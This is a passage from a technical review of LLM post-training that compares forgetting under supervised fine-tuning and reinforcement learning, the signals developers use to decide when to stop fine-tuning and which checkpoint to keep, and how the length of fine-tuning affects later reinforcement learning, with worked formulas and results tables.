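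Length can't fully explain the decline, even for the model that the team measured. Its MMLU score fell by 19.6 points, more than twice as much as its IFEval score, and brevity doesn't explain wrong choices on a multiple-choice test.

The team's remedy, FINCH, changes only the learning rate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the damage one training step can do to old tasks is limited by the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH therefore sets

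$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $L_i$ is a running average of the training loss, and $\kappa$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A loss of 4 gives half the learning rate of a loss of 1, so the model moves cautiously while the material is still strange to it. Averaged over four general tests and added up over the six cases, the losses came to 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Accuracy on the new subjects was about the same or better. Simply using a small learning rate throughout also reduced forgetting, but the models then learned much less about the invented authors.

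### Does learning to reason make a model less obedient?

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 math prompts. The problems range from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics, and each comes with one, two or three constraints from a list of 15, such as answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models tested, met every constraint on only 50.7% of prompts.

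To see whether training was responsible, they used several methods to train four Qwen base models to reason about mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Every constraint met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

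SFT halved the share of prompts on which the model met the constraints. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, and hardly at all when the model also received a small reward for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. The other three models met the constraints on at most 10% of prompts before training. Afterward, none met them on more than nine fewer prompts out of 420, a drop that could be chance. Tang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of harm, because their models followed instructions fairly well before SFT.

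Long reasoning may be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues made a small model reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time it tried to stop, it satisfied fewer constraints. They suspect that the constraint gets lost because it is so far from the final answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Since a reminder can't restore a lost ability, the model must still have been able to follow many of the constraints it originally missed.

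*ReasonIF* (2025) reports that open reasoning models did even worse when the instructions applied to the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. Fewer than 25% of the reasoning texts complied. That result is only weak evidence about final answers, which are what most users read.

There is also good evidence that reasoning can improve instruction following. Turning reasoning on helped a Qwen model in Xu and colleagues' tests. Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason, rewarding them for meeting constraints, and these models did better on unfamiliar constraints than post-trained models that answered directly.

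These findings are compatible. A model can use reasoning to plan how to meet a constraint, and training can teach it to do so. Training that rewards only correct mathematics does not reward this planning, and SFT on someone else's solutions may teach the model to ignore constraints that those solutions were not written to meet.

### Distance from the starting model

The main general account of forgetting is that a model forgets more the further training moves it from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps small. For a starting model $P$ and a trained model $Q$, it is

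$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt. Suppose that a model answers a mathematics question in only two ways, both correct. It gives a full explanation 80% of the time and a bare answer 20% of the time. SFT on bare answers then changes the split to 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36$$

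A smaller change, to 70% and 30%, gives 0.03, and no change gives 0. The order of $P$ and $Q$ also matters, since swapping them in the first case gives 1.15.

The model's accuracy on this question is 100% before and after training, so the shift towards bare answers did not improve it. The shift could still hurt instruction following if the model also starts giving bare answers to prompts that ask for 300 words. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness would give both kinds of answer the same reward, so it would not push the model to change how often it gives each one.

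Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and measured forgetting on six other tests, including IFEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the other scores nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

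They then looked for a quantity that predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than the size of the change in the model's parameters. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

The image experiment also separated the effect of how far training moves the network from the effect of the training method. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting, but ordinary examples train a model to answer the way someone else would. Reinforcement learning mostly keeps the model close to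 where it started because the model learns from responses it was already likely to write.

### Replies to the KL account

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, SFT lowered the average score on other tests, including IFEval, by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning did not lower that average, and it improved the MMLU score more. They also agree that this is because the model learns from its own responses. SFT on responses the model wrote before training still caused forgetting, but SFT on new responses it wrote at the start of each epoch caused little. However, they found that KL divergence did not always track forgetting.

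Other results are split on whether greater divergence goes with more forgetting. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT produced both the largest divergence and the most forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier ability. The divergence compares outputs on the new task, so it can miss changes inside the model that affect other tasks.

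The source of the training examples also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT of a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model on solutions written by a large Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model and even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA. This fits the idea of distance, since a Qwen model would probably have written similar solutions itself.

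One remedy is to mix old data into the new training set. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that this preserves the old behaviour, while SFT on new data alone eventually erases it. A developer could, for example, add constrained prompts to a mathematics dataset. Another remedy is to limit how much the model changes at each stage, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*. On two tasks, they cut a loss of over 53% to under 5%. Their forgetting tests covered knowledge, arithmetic and programming, so whether the method protects instruction following is unknown.

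### When a fall in IFEval is a useful alarm

IFEval is most useful as a warning that training has done damage when the new training data contain no constraints and the model scored well beforehand. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to use software tools and checked their scores on five general tests. IFEval scores fell the most for all four models, by 7.7 to 13.1 points, while no other test score fell by more than 6.5. A developer watching only MMLU, which fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, might have thought the training was harmless.

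A drop in the instruction-following score doesn't show what has gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues also tried a method in which the model learns from its own responses, guided by a copy of itself that can see the correct answer. Qwen3-8B-Base's IFEval score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%, while none of its other four scores dropped by even one point. The result also casts some doubt on the view that learning from its own responses keeps a model from forgetting.

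A model can also lose other abilities without its IFEval score falling. In one of Prashant and colleagues' runs with a small learning rate, IFEval rose by 3.1 points while MMLU and HellaSwag each fell by more than three. The score is even less informative if the new training data include IFEval-style constraints, because practice on those constraints can keep the score up while the model gets worse at following other instructions.

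## Which signals show when to stop supervised fine-tuning?

Training less can limit forgetting, but stopping too early leaves the model without the skill the training was meant to teach. Developers can end a run as soon as some measurement stops improving, or let it finish and use the measurement to choose among the saved checkpoints. The usual measurements are an instruction-following score, validation loss, and accuracy on held-out tasks, which are problems kept out of training that the model has to answer itself.

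### A plateau in instruction following

If the purpose of SFT is to make a model answer requests instead of continuing them, training could stop once the model reliably answers requests. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) proposes this rule and a metric for applying it, the Instruction Following Score (IFS).

They took the opening messages of conversations from OpenAssistant, a public chat dataset, and cut about half of them short, which gave 7,340 prompts. Given the fragment "Write a letter asking my", a base model might continue with "landlord to repair the heating". A model trained for conversation should ask for the rest of the request. A small classifier, 97% accurate on its own validation data, labels each response as an answer or a continuation. The score is

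$$\text{IFS} = \frac{\text{responses labelled as answers}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The team then fine-tuned two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 410,000 examples. The IFS levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data.

To test whether the models were still changing in other ways, the team wrote ObjecQA, 100 questions about preferences, such as whether coffee is better than tea. GPT-3.5 sorted the responses into those that took a side and those that set out the options or declined to choose. A model scores higher the less often it takes a side. Most of the rise in this score came after the first 8,000 examples, and the score kept rising long after the IFS had flattened. AlShikh and colleagues concluded that the models learned the format of a conversation first and new content later. Stopping between the two phases would, in theory, produce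 a model that answers questions but otherwise stays close to the base model.

The IFS measures only the tone of a response, as the team intended. A 140-word letter to a landlord counts as an answer even if the limit was 100 words, and so does a false statement. One of the team's examples of an acceptable response wrongly says that cut onions release sulfuric acid. A model could score 0.95 on this test and still fail most of IFEval.

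A model can score well on the IFS without fine-tuning. Adding a short label after each prompt to announce the response raised the base 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 0.34 to 0.75. Much of what the IFS measures is therefore whether the model detects that a reply is expected.

The published baselines are also inconsistent. LLaMA-13B scores 0.81 in a table of models tested without added text, but 0.31 in a second table under the same condition. LLaMA-33B scores 0.74 in the first table and 0.33 in the second. The higher figures are identical to the second table's results with the label, so the team probably copied the wrong rows. That mistake wouldn't affect the plateau, which comes from separate measurements. It is harder to explain why GPT-2, a base model from 2019, scored 0.68 when text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 0.62.

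ObjecQA is also a weak basis for a stopping rule. The team admits that the choice of what to test was arbitrary, and with 100 questions the standard error can be as large as five points. A rising score may not be bad either, since a model that won't choose between coffee and tea may have learned exactly what the examples were meant to teach. The experiment shows that a model's expressed opinions can keep changing after its tone has settled, but it doesn't show that the model would have been better if training had stopped.

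Models seem to need more training to obey exact constraints than to adopt a conversational tone. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares models trained on a full dataset with models trained on 10% of it, selected by one of five methods. The table shows their IFEval results, averaged over the benchmark's four scores.

| Model and dataset | All the data | Best 10% subset |
|---|---|---|
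| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 |

The full dataset did best in every row, although the gap in the second row is small. The subsets did better on most other benchmarks. Llama scored 47.5 on GSM8K after training on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 55.2 after training on one of the 10% subsets. A developer relying on IFEval would have chosen the full dataset, even though training on less data gave a better GSM8K score.

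These results don't strictly contradict the earlier plateau, because the subsets contained fewer than 8,000 examples each. They also don't show where IFEval scores level off, since the study compared only two amounts of data on this benchmark. Every model trained for three epochs, so the models with ten times the data also took about ten times as many training steps, and either difference could have raised the score.

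IFEval scores eventually level off. In the *Rufus-Air* run, they did so within the first epoch, but that epoch contained about nine million examples. The point at which scores level off depends on how hard the test is, and a flat score shows only that the tested skill has stopped improving.

### Validation loss

Validation loss is the traditional signal. Because it rises once a model starts to overfit, the textbook advice is to stop at its minimum.

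In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that they couldn't use held-out loss to decide when to stop. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. Perplexity on held-out examples rose during training while the quality of the model's responses improved. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so it ranks checkpoints in the same order as the loss. The team instead picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts.

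The chosen model did well for its time. In a manual check of 50 of its responses, 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. But a choice made by hand on 50 prompts is hard to reproduce, and the 65-billion-parameter model is only one case.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from language models trained as agents, which act in several steps and use tools. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It trained on a much larger Qwen model's complete demonstrations for 1,000 questions, with one to four per question. Runs lasted three, five or seven epochs. After every epoch, the researchers tested the model on 3,000 new questions and measured validation loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other questions.

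In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch had the lowest loss. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in two of the seven-epoch runs.

| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
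|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Four | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the differences among the later epochs could easily be chance. But the improvement after the first epoch is too large and too consistent across runs to explain that way.

Loss and accuracy can move apart because loss depends heavily on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions with one word each and always gives the word it considers most probable. An early checkpoint assigns the right word a probability of 0.6 on six questions and 0.3 on the other four, where it prefers a wrong word. A later checkpoint assigns the right word 0.95 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the average loss rises as well:

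$$\text{early: } -0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.79$$

$$\text{later: } -0.8\log 0.95 - 0.2\log 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

The two confident mistakes outweigh the improvement on everything else. Longer responses add another reason, because the loss rewards a model for predicting the demonstration's exact words, but an agent can reach the right answer through different searches. Neither study establishes which effect was responsible.

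### Where loss is a better guide

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that lower loss was associated with better responses. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets from real companies, varying the learning rate and batch size. Some runs updated the whole model, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. GPT-5.5 then graded each model's responses using an evaluation designed for the company's task.

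The rank correlation between loss and graded quality was negative in all four combinations of model and method, ranging from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88. On two of the four datasets in the Qwen3-8B full fine-tuning group, loss and quality were almost unrelated, but those runs also had nearly the same loss, so there was little variation to correlate with quality.

This is good evidence for using loss to choose a learning rate. It is weaker evidence for using loss to decide when to stop, because all of these runs lasted exactly one epoch. Loss could be useful for ranking different runs of equal length but misleading for ranking successive checkpoints of one run.

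The training data were also unusually favourable because every example response had already passed the company's evaluation. A model that imitated the examples more closely was therefore bound to move towards responses that score well. Ordinary datasets contain many responses that no one has checked this way.

When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs, validation loss began to rise after about two, and the graded quality of the responses didn't improve beyond that point. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have worked much better for them than for the Wikipedia agent. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss, but training for more than about two epochs still wasn't worthwhile.

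The size of the dataset doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The company datasets had thousands of examples, but the Wikipedia agent kept improving past the first epoch even with four demonstrations for each of its 1,000 questions. The task may matter more, because an agent has to continue from its own searches, including bad ones, while the loss is measured only on steps that follow someone else's good searches.

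Comparing the losses of different models is even riskier. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss on the example responses for some of the company tasks than Qwen models of similar size, but the grader rated Llama's own responses lower.

### Accuracy on held-out tasks

The remaining option is to have each checkpoint do the task and keep the one that does it best. This measures what the developer wants directly, but it costs more, because the model has to write full responses and someone has to supply the correct answers. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how much it helps. (This Chang is not the Chang of *Rufus-Air*.)

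Their main analysis covers 60 completed runs in which models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned mathematics from just under 2,700 examples. Most runs lasted about three epochs and produced 10 or 11 checkpoints. The runs fall into 19 configurations, each a particular combination of model, dataset and training settings repeated at least three times with different random seeds. For every run, the team applied three rules for choosing a checkpoint:

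- Generated accuracy: keep the checkpoint that solves the most validation problems.
- Agreement: find the most common answer to each problem among all the checkpoints, then keep the checkpoint that gives the common answer most often. This needs no answer key.
- Loss: keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

They compared these with the simplest policy, keeping the last checkpoint. They also varied the number of validation examples from 32 to the full set, which had 305 to 313 examples. They measured how good each chosen checkpoint was on separate test problems that were not used to choose it.

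The team distinguishes three gains that are easy to confuse. Let $A(c)$ be the test accuracy of checkpoint $c$, and let $r(n)$ be the checkpoint that rule $r$ chooses using $n$ validation examples. The first gain is over the last checkpoint, the second is over choosing by loss, and the third comes from having more validation examples:

$$G_r(n) = \text{average of } A(r(n)) - A(\text{last})$$

$$H_r(n) = G_r(n) - G_{\text{loss}}(n)$$

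$$D_r = G_r(\text{full}) - G_r(32)$$

The average covers many random selections of $n$ examples. Suppose the last checkpoint solves 70% of the test problems, the one chosen by loss solves 69%, and the one chosen by generated accuracy solves 70%. Then $H$ is one point and $G$ is zero. Choosing by accuracy gives a better result than choosing by loss, but no better than the last checkpoint, which the developer would have kept anyway.

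The real results were close to that example. All figures in the table are percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Gain over last checkpoint, 32 examples | Gain over last checkpoint, full set | Gain over loss, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | −0.31 (−0.71 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) |
| Agreement | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.12) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) |
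| Loss | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.14) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | |

With the full validation set, choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy did 0.71 points better than choosing them by loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint. Using the full set instead of 32 examples raised the test accuracy of the selected checkpoints by 0.32 points when chosen by generated accuracy and 0.29 points when chosen by agreement, and both intervals exclude zero. When chosen by loss, the improvement was 0.05 points, which could be chance.

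Choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy could still help or hurt slightly on average, since the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.35. It did better than using the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and worse in 10, roughly what one would expect if the rule made no difference.

The team repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on common-sense questions, fixing the whole procedure before training began. They used 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. Choosing the checkpoint by generated accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than choosing it by loss and 0.09 points higher than using the last checkpoint, again with an interval that includes zero. In a further test with 1,024 validation problems from GSM8K, generated accuracy was 0.35 points better than the last checkpoint and 0.45 better than loss, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero with only four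 configurations.

The Wikipedia agent's results fit the same pattern. In half of its 12 published runs, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy or tied for it. Across all 12, the best checkpoint beat the last by an average of only 0.3 points.

### Why the last checkpoint does well

The learning rate is probably part of the explanation. Developers usually lower it towards zero during a run, so the updates shrink from large changes to small corrections. A checkpoint saved halfway through hasn't had those corrections. O'Neill and colleagues compared a gradually falling learning rate with a constant one. At their recommended setting for LoRA, the falling rate led to a lower validation loss in all six comparisons.

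This also means that stopping a long run early isn't the same as planning a short one. In the Wikipedia experiment with one demonstration per question, the third checkpoint of the seven-epoch run scored 51.7%, while the end of the three-epoch run scored 49.7%. The gap in scores might be chance, but the models differed even though they had seen the same data the same number of times.

Keeping the last checkpoint works only if the planned number of epochs was sensible. Chang, Zhang and Wu mostly studied runs of about three epochs, a common choice. *LIMA* trained for 15 epochs but kept no checkpoint from after the tenth. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, models that learned unfamiliar facts over 50 epochs ended up much worse than they had been at their best. A developer who plans to keep the last checkpoint therefore has to choose the number of epochs based on earlier runs of different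 lengths.

Accuracy on held-out tasks sometimes can't be measured. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also trained agents to carry out tasks on a computer's command line, but the training tasks came without any program to check the results, so there was no way to measure accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind. Training ran for seven epochs, and the last checkpoint was kept. Many developers of general assistants are in a similar position, because no program can grade outputs such as a letter to a landlord.

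### Selecting and testing on the same questions

Across a wider set of 75 runs by Chang, Zhang and Wu, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run were 3.5 points apart on the test problems, and the best was on average 0.97 points ahead of the last. Choosing the best checkpoint may gain less than 0.97 points on new problems, because a checkpoint can come first partly through luck.

Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each one on a different set of 300 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the developer reports the highest score, it will by chance overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about four points on average. In practice, all the checkpoints answer the same problems and make many of the same mistakes, so the overstatement is smaller.

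To measure it, Chang, Zhang and Wu split each test set in half at random. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, then compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves:

$$B = G_{\text{same half}} - G_{\text{other half}}$$

If the chosen checkpoint were really better, its gains on the two halves would be about equal and $B$ would be close to zero. Across 200 random splits for each of the 75 runs, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. Almost all of the apparent gain came from testing the checkpoint on the same problems used to choose it.

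Choosing the checkpoint by agreement produced a smaller bias of 0.31 points. A rule that uses the test questions can favour a checkpoint that happens to do well on them, even if the rule doesn't use an answer key.

The same caution applies to the 2.1 to 6.7 points of accuracy that the Wikipedia agent would have lost if the researchers had chosen checkpoints by lowest loss. Each figure compares a run's lowest-loss checkpoint with its most accurate one, using the same questions they used to pick the most accurate one, so some of the difference is luck. Luck can't explain most of it, because the last checkpoint, which no one selected for its score, also beat the first-epoch checkpoint in every run, usually by two points or more. The researchers avoided this bias in their main results by testing the chosen checkpoints on 7,405 separate questions.

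A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest IFEval score and then publishes that score tends to overstate the model's performance. If the scores of ten equally good checkpoints varied independently, and only by Lambert's 0.88-point standard deviation for repeated runs, the highest score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the gap between the first and fifth of the leading models in Alibaba's February comparison. Splitting IFEval's 541 prompts into one set for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting its score would remove the bias but make both scores noisier.

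### Losses outside the target task

None of the three signals tests broadly for lost abilities. An instruction-following score measures only how well a model follows instructions. Validation loss and task accuracy are usually measured on the same kind of material as the training data, so a mathematics model can keep improving on both while its knowledge of history gets worse. Chang, Zhang and Wu tested their mathematics runs on mathematics, and the last checkpoint might look less attractive if the comparison included everything the models could do before fine-tuning.

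In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment on the number of epochs, the graded quality of responses on the company tasks stopped improving after about two epochs, while IFEval scores declined. A developer watching only the company tasks would have seen no harm in continuing.

The same team tested whether lost abilities could be detected from a model's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. Among checkpoints with similar loss, higher sensitivity went with slightly better results on the company task and slightly worse ones on IFEval, where the correlation was only −0.19. The IFEval correlation was much stronger, at −0.71, in a comparison of two training algorithms, but that comparison involved just eight checkpoints. Sensitivity can therefore at best supplement direct tests of the abilities.

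Using such tests to choose a checkpoint need not sacrifice much performance on the target task. In the Wikipedia agent's seven-epoch runs, the checkpoints from the third epoch onwards mostly scored too similarly to distinguish with 3,000 questions. When scores are that close, a developer can choose a checkpoint on other grounds, such as how much general knowledge it has kept or how good a starting point it is for reinforcement learning.

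## Does the answer change if reinforcement learning comes next?

If a model is released straight after SFT, the last checkpoint of a sensibly planned run is usually about as good as any other. If reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, developers care about the score after RL, and the checkpoint that scores best before RL doesn't always lead to the best final score.

### Why RL needs variety

RL can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, also learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses to it get the same reward. Otherwise, each response gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes it more or less probable:

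$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one response in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show how many groups will contain both successes and failures. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 problems.

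| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on every attempt | 30 | 20 |
| Problems solved on one attempt in eight | 0 | 80 |
| Problems never solved | 70 | 0 |
| Pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pass@64 | 30% | Almost 100% |

Model A gets the same result every time it attempts a given problem, so RL has nothing to learn from. Model B has about an 88% chance of solving each of its 80 harder problems at least once in 16 attempts, so RL can learn from roughly 70 of the 100 problems. Real models fall between these two.

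Too little SFT can leave a model with no successes to reinforce. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a first RL run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. His search agent also made no progress until a short round of SFT on a few hundred examples taught it to write well-formed queries. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports the same problem in a model learning to use tools over several turns, whose reward rose steadily with SFT but collapsed to near zero without it.

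A little SFT may be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), every model that had some SFT before GRPO beat the one that had none, even when the SFT consisted of eight corrupted examples that showed only the form of an answer.

Too much SFT may instead teach a model to answer in one fixed way. Yu and colleagues describe a trade-off between imitating the examples closely and keeping enough variety for RL to explore. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, calls the best length of SFT an open question, and about half of the papers it compares skip SFT altogether.

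### Predicting the score after RL

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether SFT scores predict scores after RL. The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments took more than a million GPU hours. A single RL run could last five days, so a reliable prediction would save a developer from running RL on every candidate.

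In one setting, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL, which makes it informative but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

The mismatch was clearest when the team repeated the same examples. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest example solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to worse results after RL than training on a random selection. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model would already write, so it learns less from them.

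The team then tried two other predictors, the loss on held-out examples and pass@64. They fitted a straight line to the results of half the models, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in final scores that the prediction accounts for, and the rank correlation measures how well the prediction orders the models.

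| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | Measure | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | | $R^2$ | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | | $R^2$ | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
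| | | $R^2$ | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | Rank correlation | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |
| | | $R^2$ | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 raised the rank correlation by 0.14 to 0.28. Held-out loss did nearly as well when the models had trained on the same kind of examples. The team couldn't use held-out loss to compare different selections of examples, because each selection had its own held-out set and some sets are easier to predict. The $R^2$ figures in the upper half of the table are rough, since several changed by about 0.3 depending on how the models were split.

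Held-out loss was a poor way to choose a checkpoint when no RL followed, but here it helps predict how much a model will gain from RL. As training repeated the examples, accuracy and held-out loss both rose, and the models with the highest loss gained least from RL. A rising loss can therefore be harmless if training ends there but a bad sign if RL follows. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64, rather than simply taking the model with the lowest loss.

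More SFT was sometimes better even when RL followed. In most of the experiments, training for two epochs on half of the examples gave a better final model than training for one epoch on all of them.

The predictions may not work for every family of models. The team also trained Qwen3 models but left them out of the numerical comparison. The final scores of these models hardly depended on their SFT, and in some runs fell as SFT continued. The team measured pass@64 and the final scores on the same seven benchmarks, so it's unclear whether pass@64 in mathematics would predict gains in anything else.

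### When pass@k gets the order wrong

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the loss function used in SFT and then gave every model the same RL on logic puzzles. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variant that trains only on tokens the model already considers highly probable scored best before RL and worst afterwards. Ranking the variants by pass@k before RL didn't always match their ranking after RL either.

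The team blames a mismatch between the authors of the responses. In SFT the model learns from text that another model wrote, while in RL it learns from its own. An example may spend many tokens on a line of reasoning that the model would almost never follow by itself, so RL will rarely come back to it. Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to such tokens during SFT. One version multiplies the loss at position $t$ by

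$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(y_j)}{P_{\text{source}}(y_j)}$$

where both probabilities take the prompt and earlier tokens into account, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of early tokens. Suppose three tokens remain in an example, and the model finds each of them half as probable as the source did. With $\gamma = 1$, the current token gets a weight of one eighth. In practice, the software caps very large and very small weights. On the puzzles, PEAR raised the Qwen model's score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%.

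*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* reports an even weaker link between accuracy before and after RL, with no statistically significant correlation when each value of $k$ was tested separately. That doesn't show that there is no relationship, but it fits the view that a low score after SFT needn't rule a model out.

### Stopping too early and too late

Tool use shows more clearly that RL can fail after either too little or too much fine-tuning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions in which a stronger model ran Python code. They then started RL from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training collapsed from epochs 1 and 16 but not from epoch 8. The epoch 16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch 8 checkpoint, so a developer choosing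 by accuracy would have picked a checkpoint from which RL failed.

The team chose epoch 8 using pass@k and rollout length, which is the length of a complete attempt, including any tool calls. Together these follow three phases of learning:

- Early in SFT, the model calls the tool often but uses it badly. It repeats checks or gets stuck in loops, so its attempts grow long, more of them hit the length limit, and accuracy drops.
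- Later, the results of its code start to help with the next step. Pass@1 and pass@8 both recover and rise.
- After that, the model has little left to learn from the examples and begins to copy incidental features of them, such as their length. Scores level off or fall.

A developer using these measurements would wait until pass@k recovers, then stop before the gains run out. The developer would have to judge both points, because the team sets no numerical threshold for either measurement.

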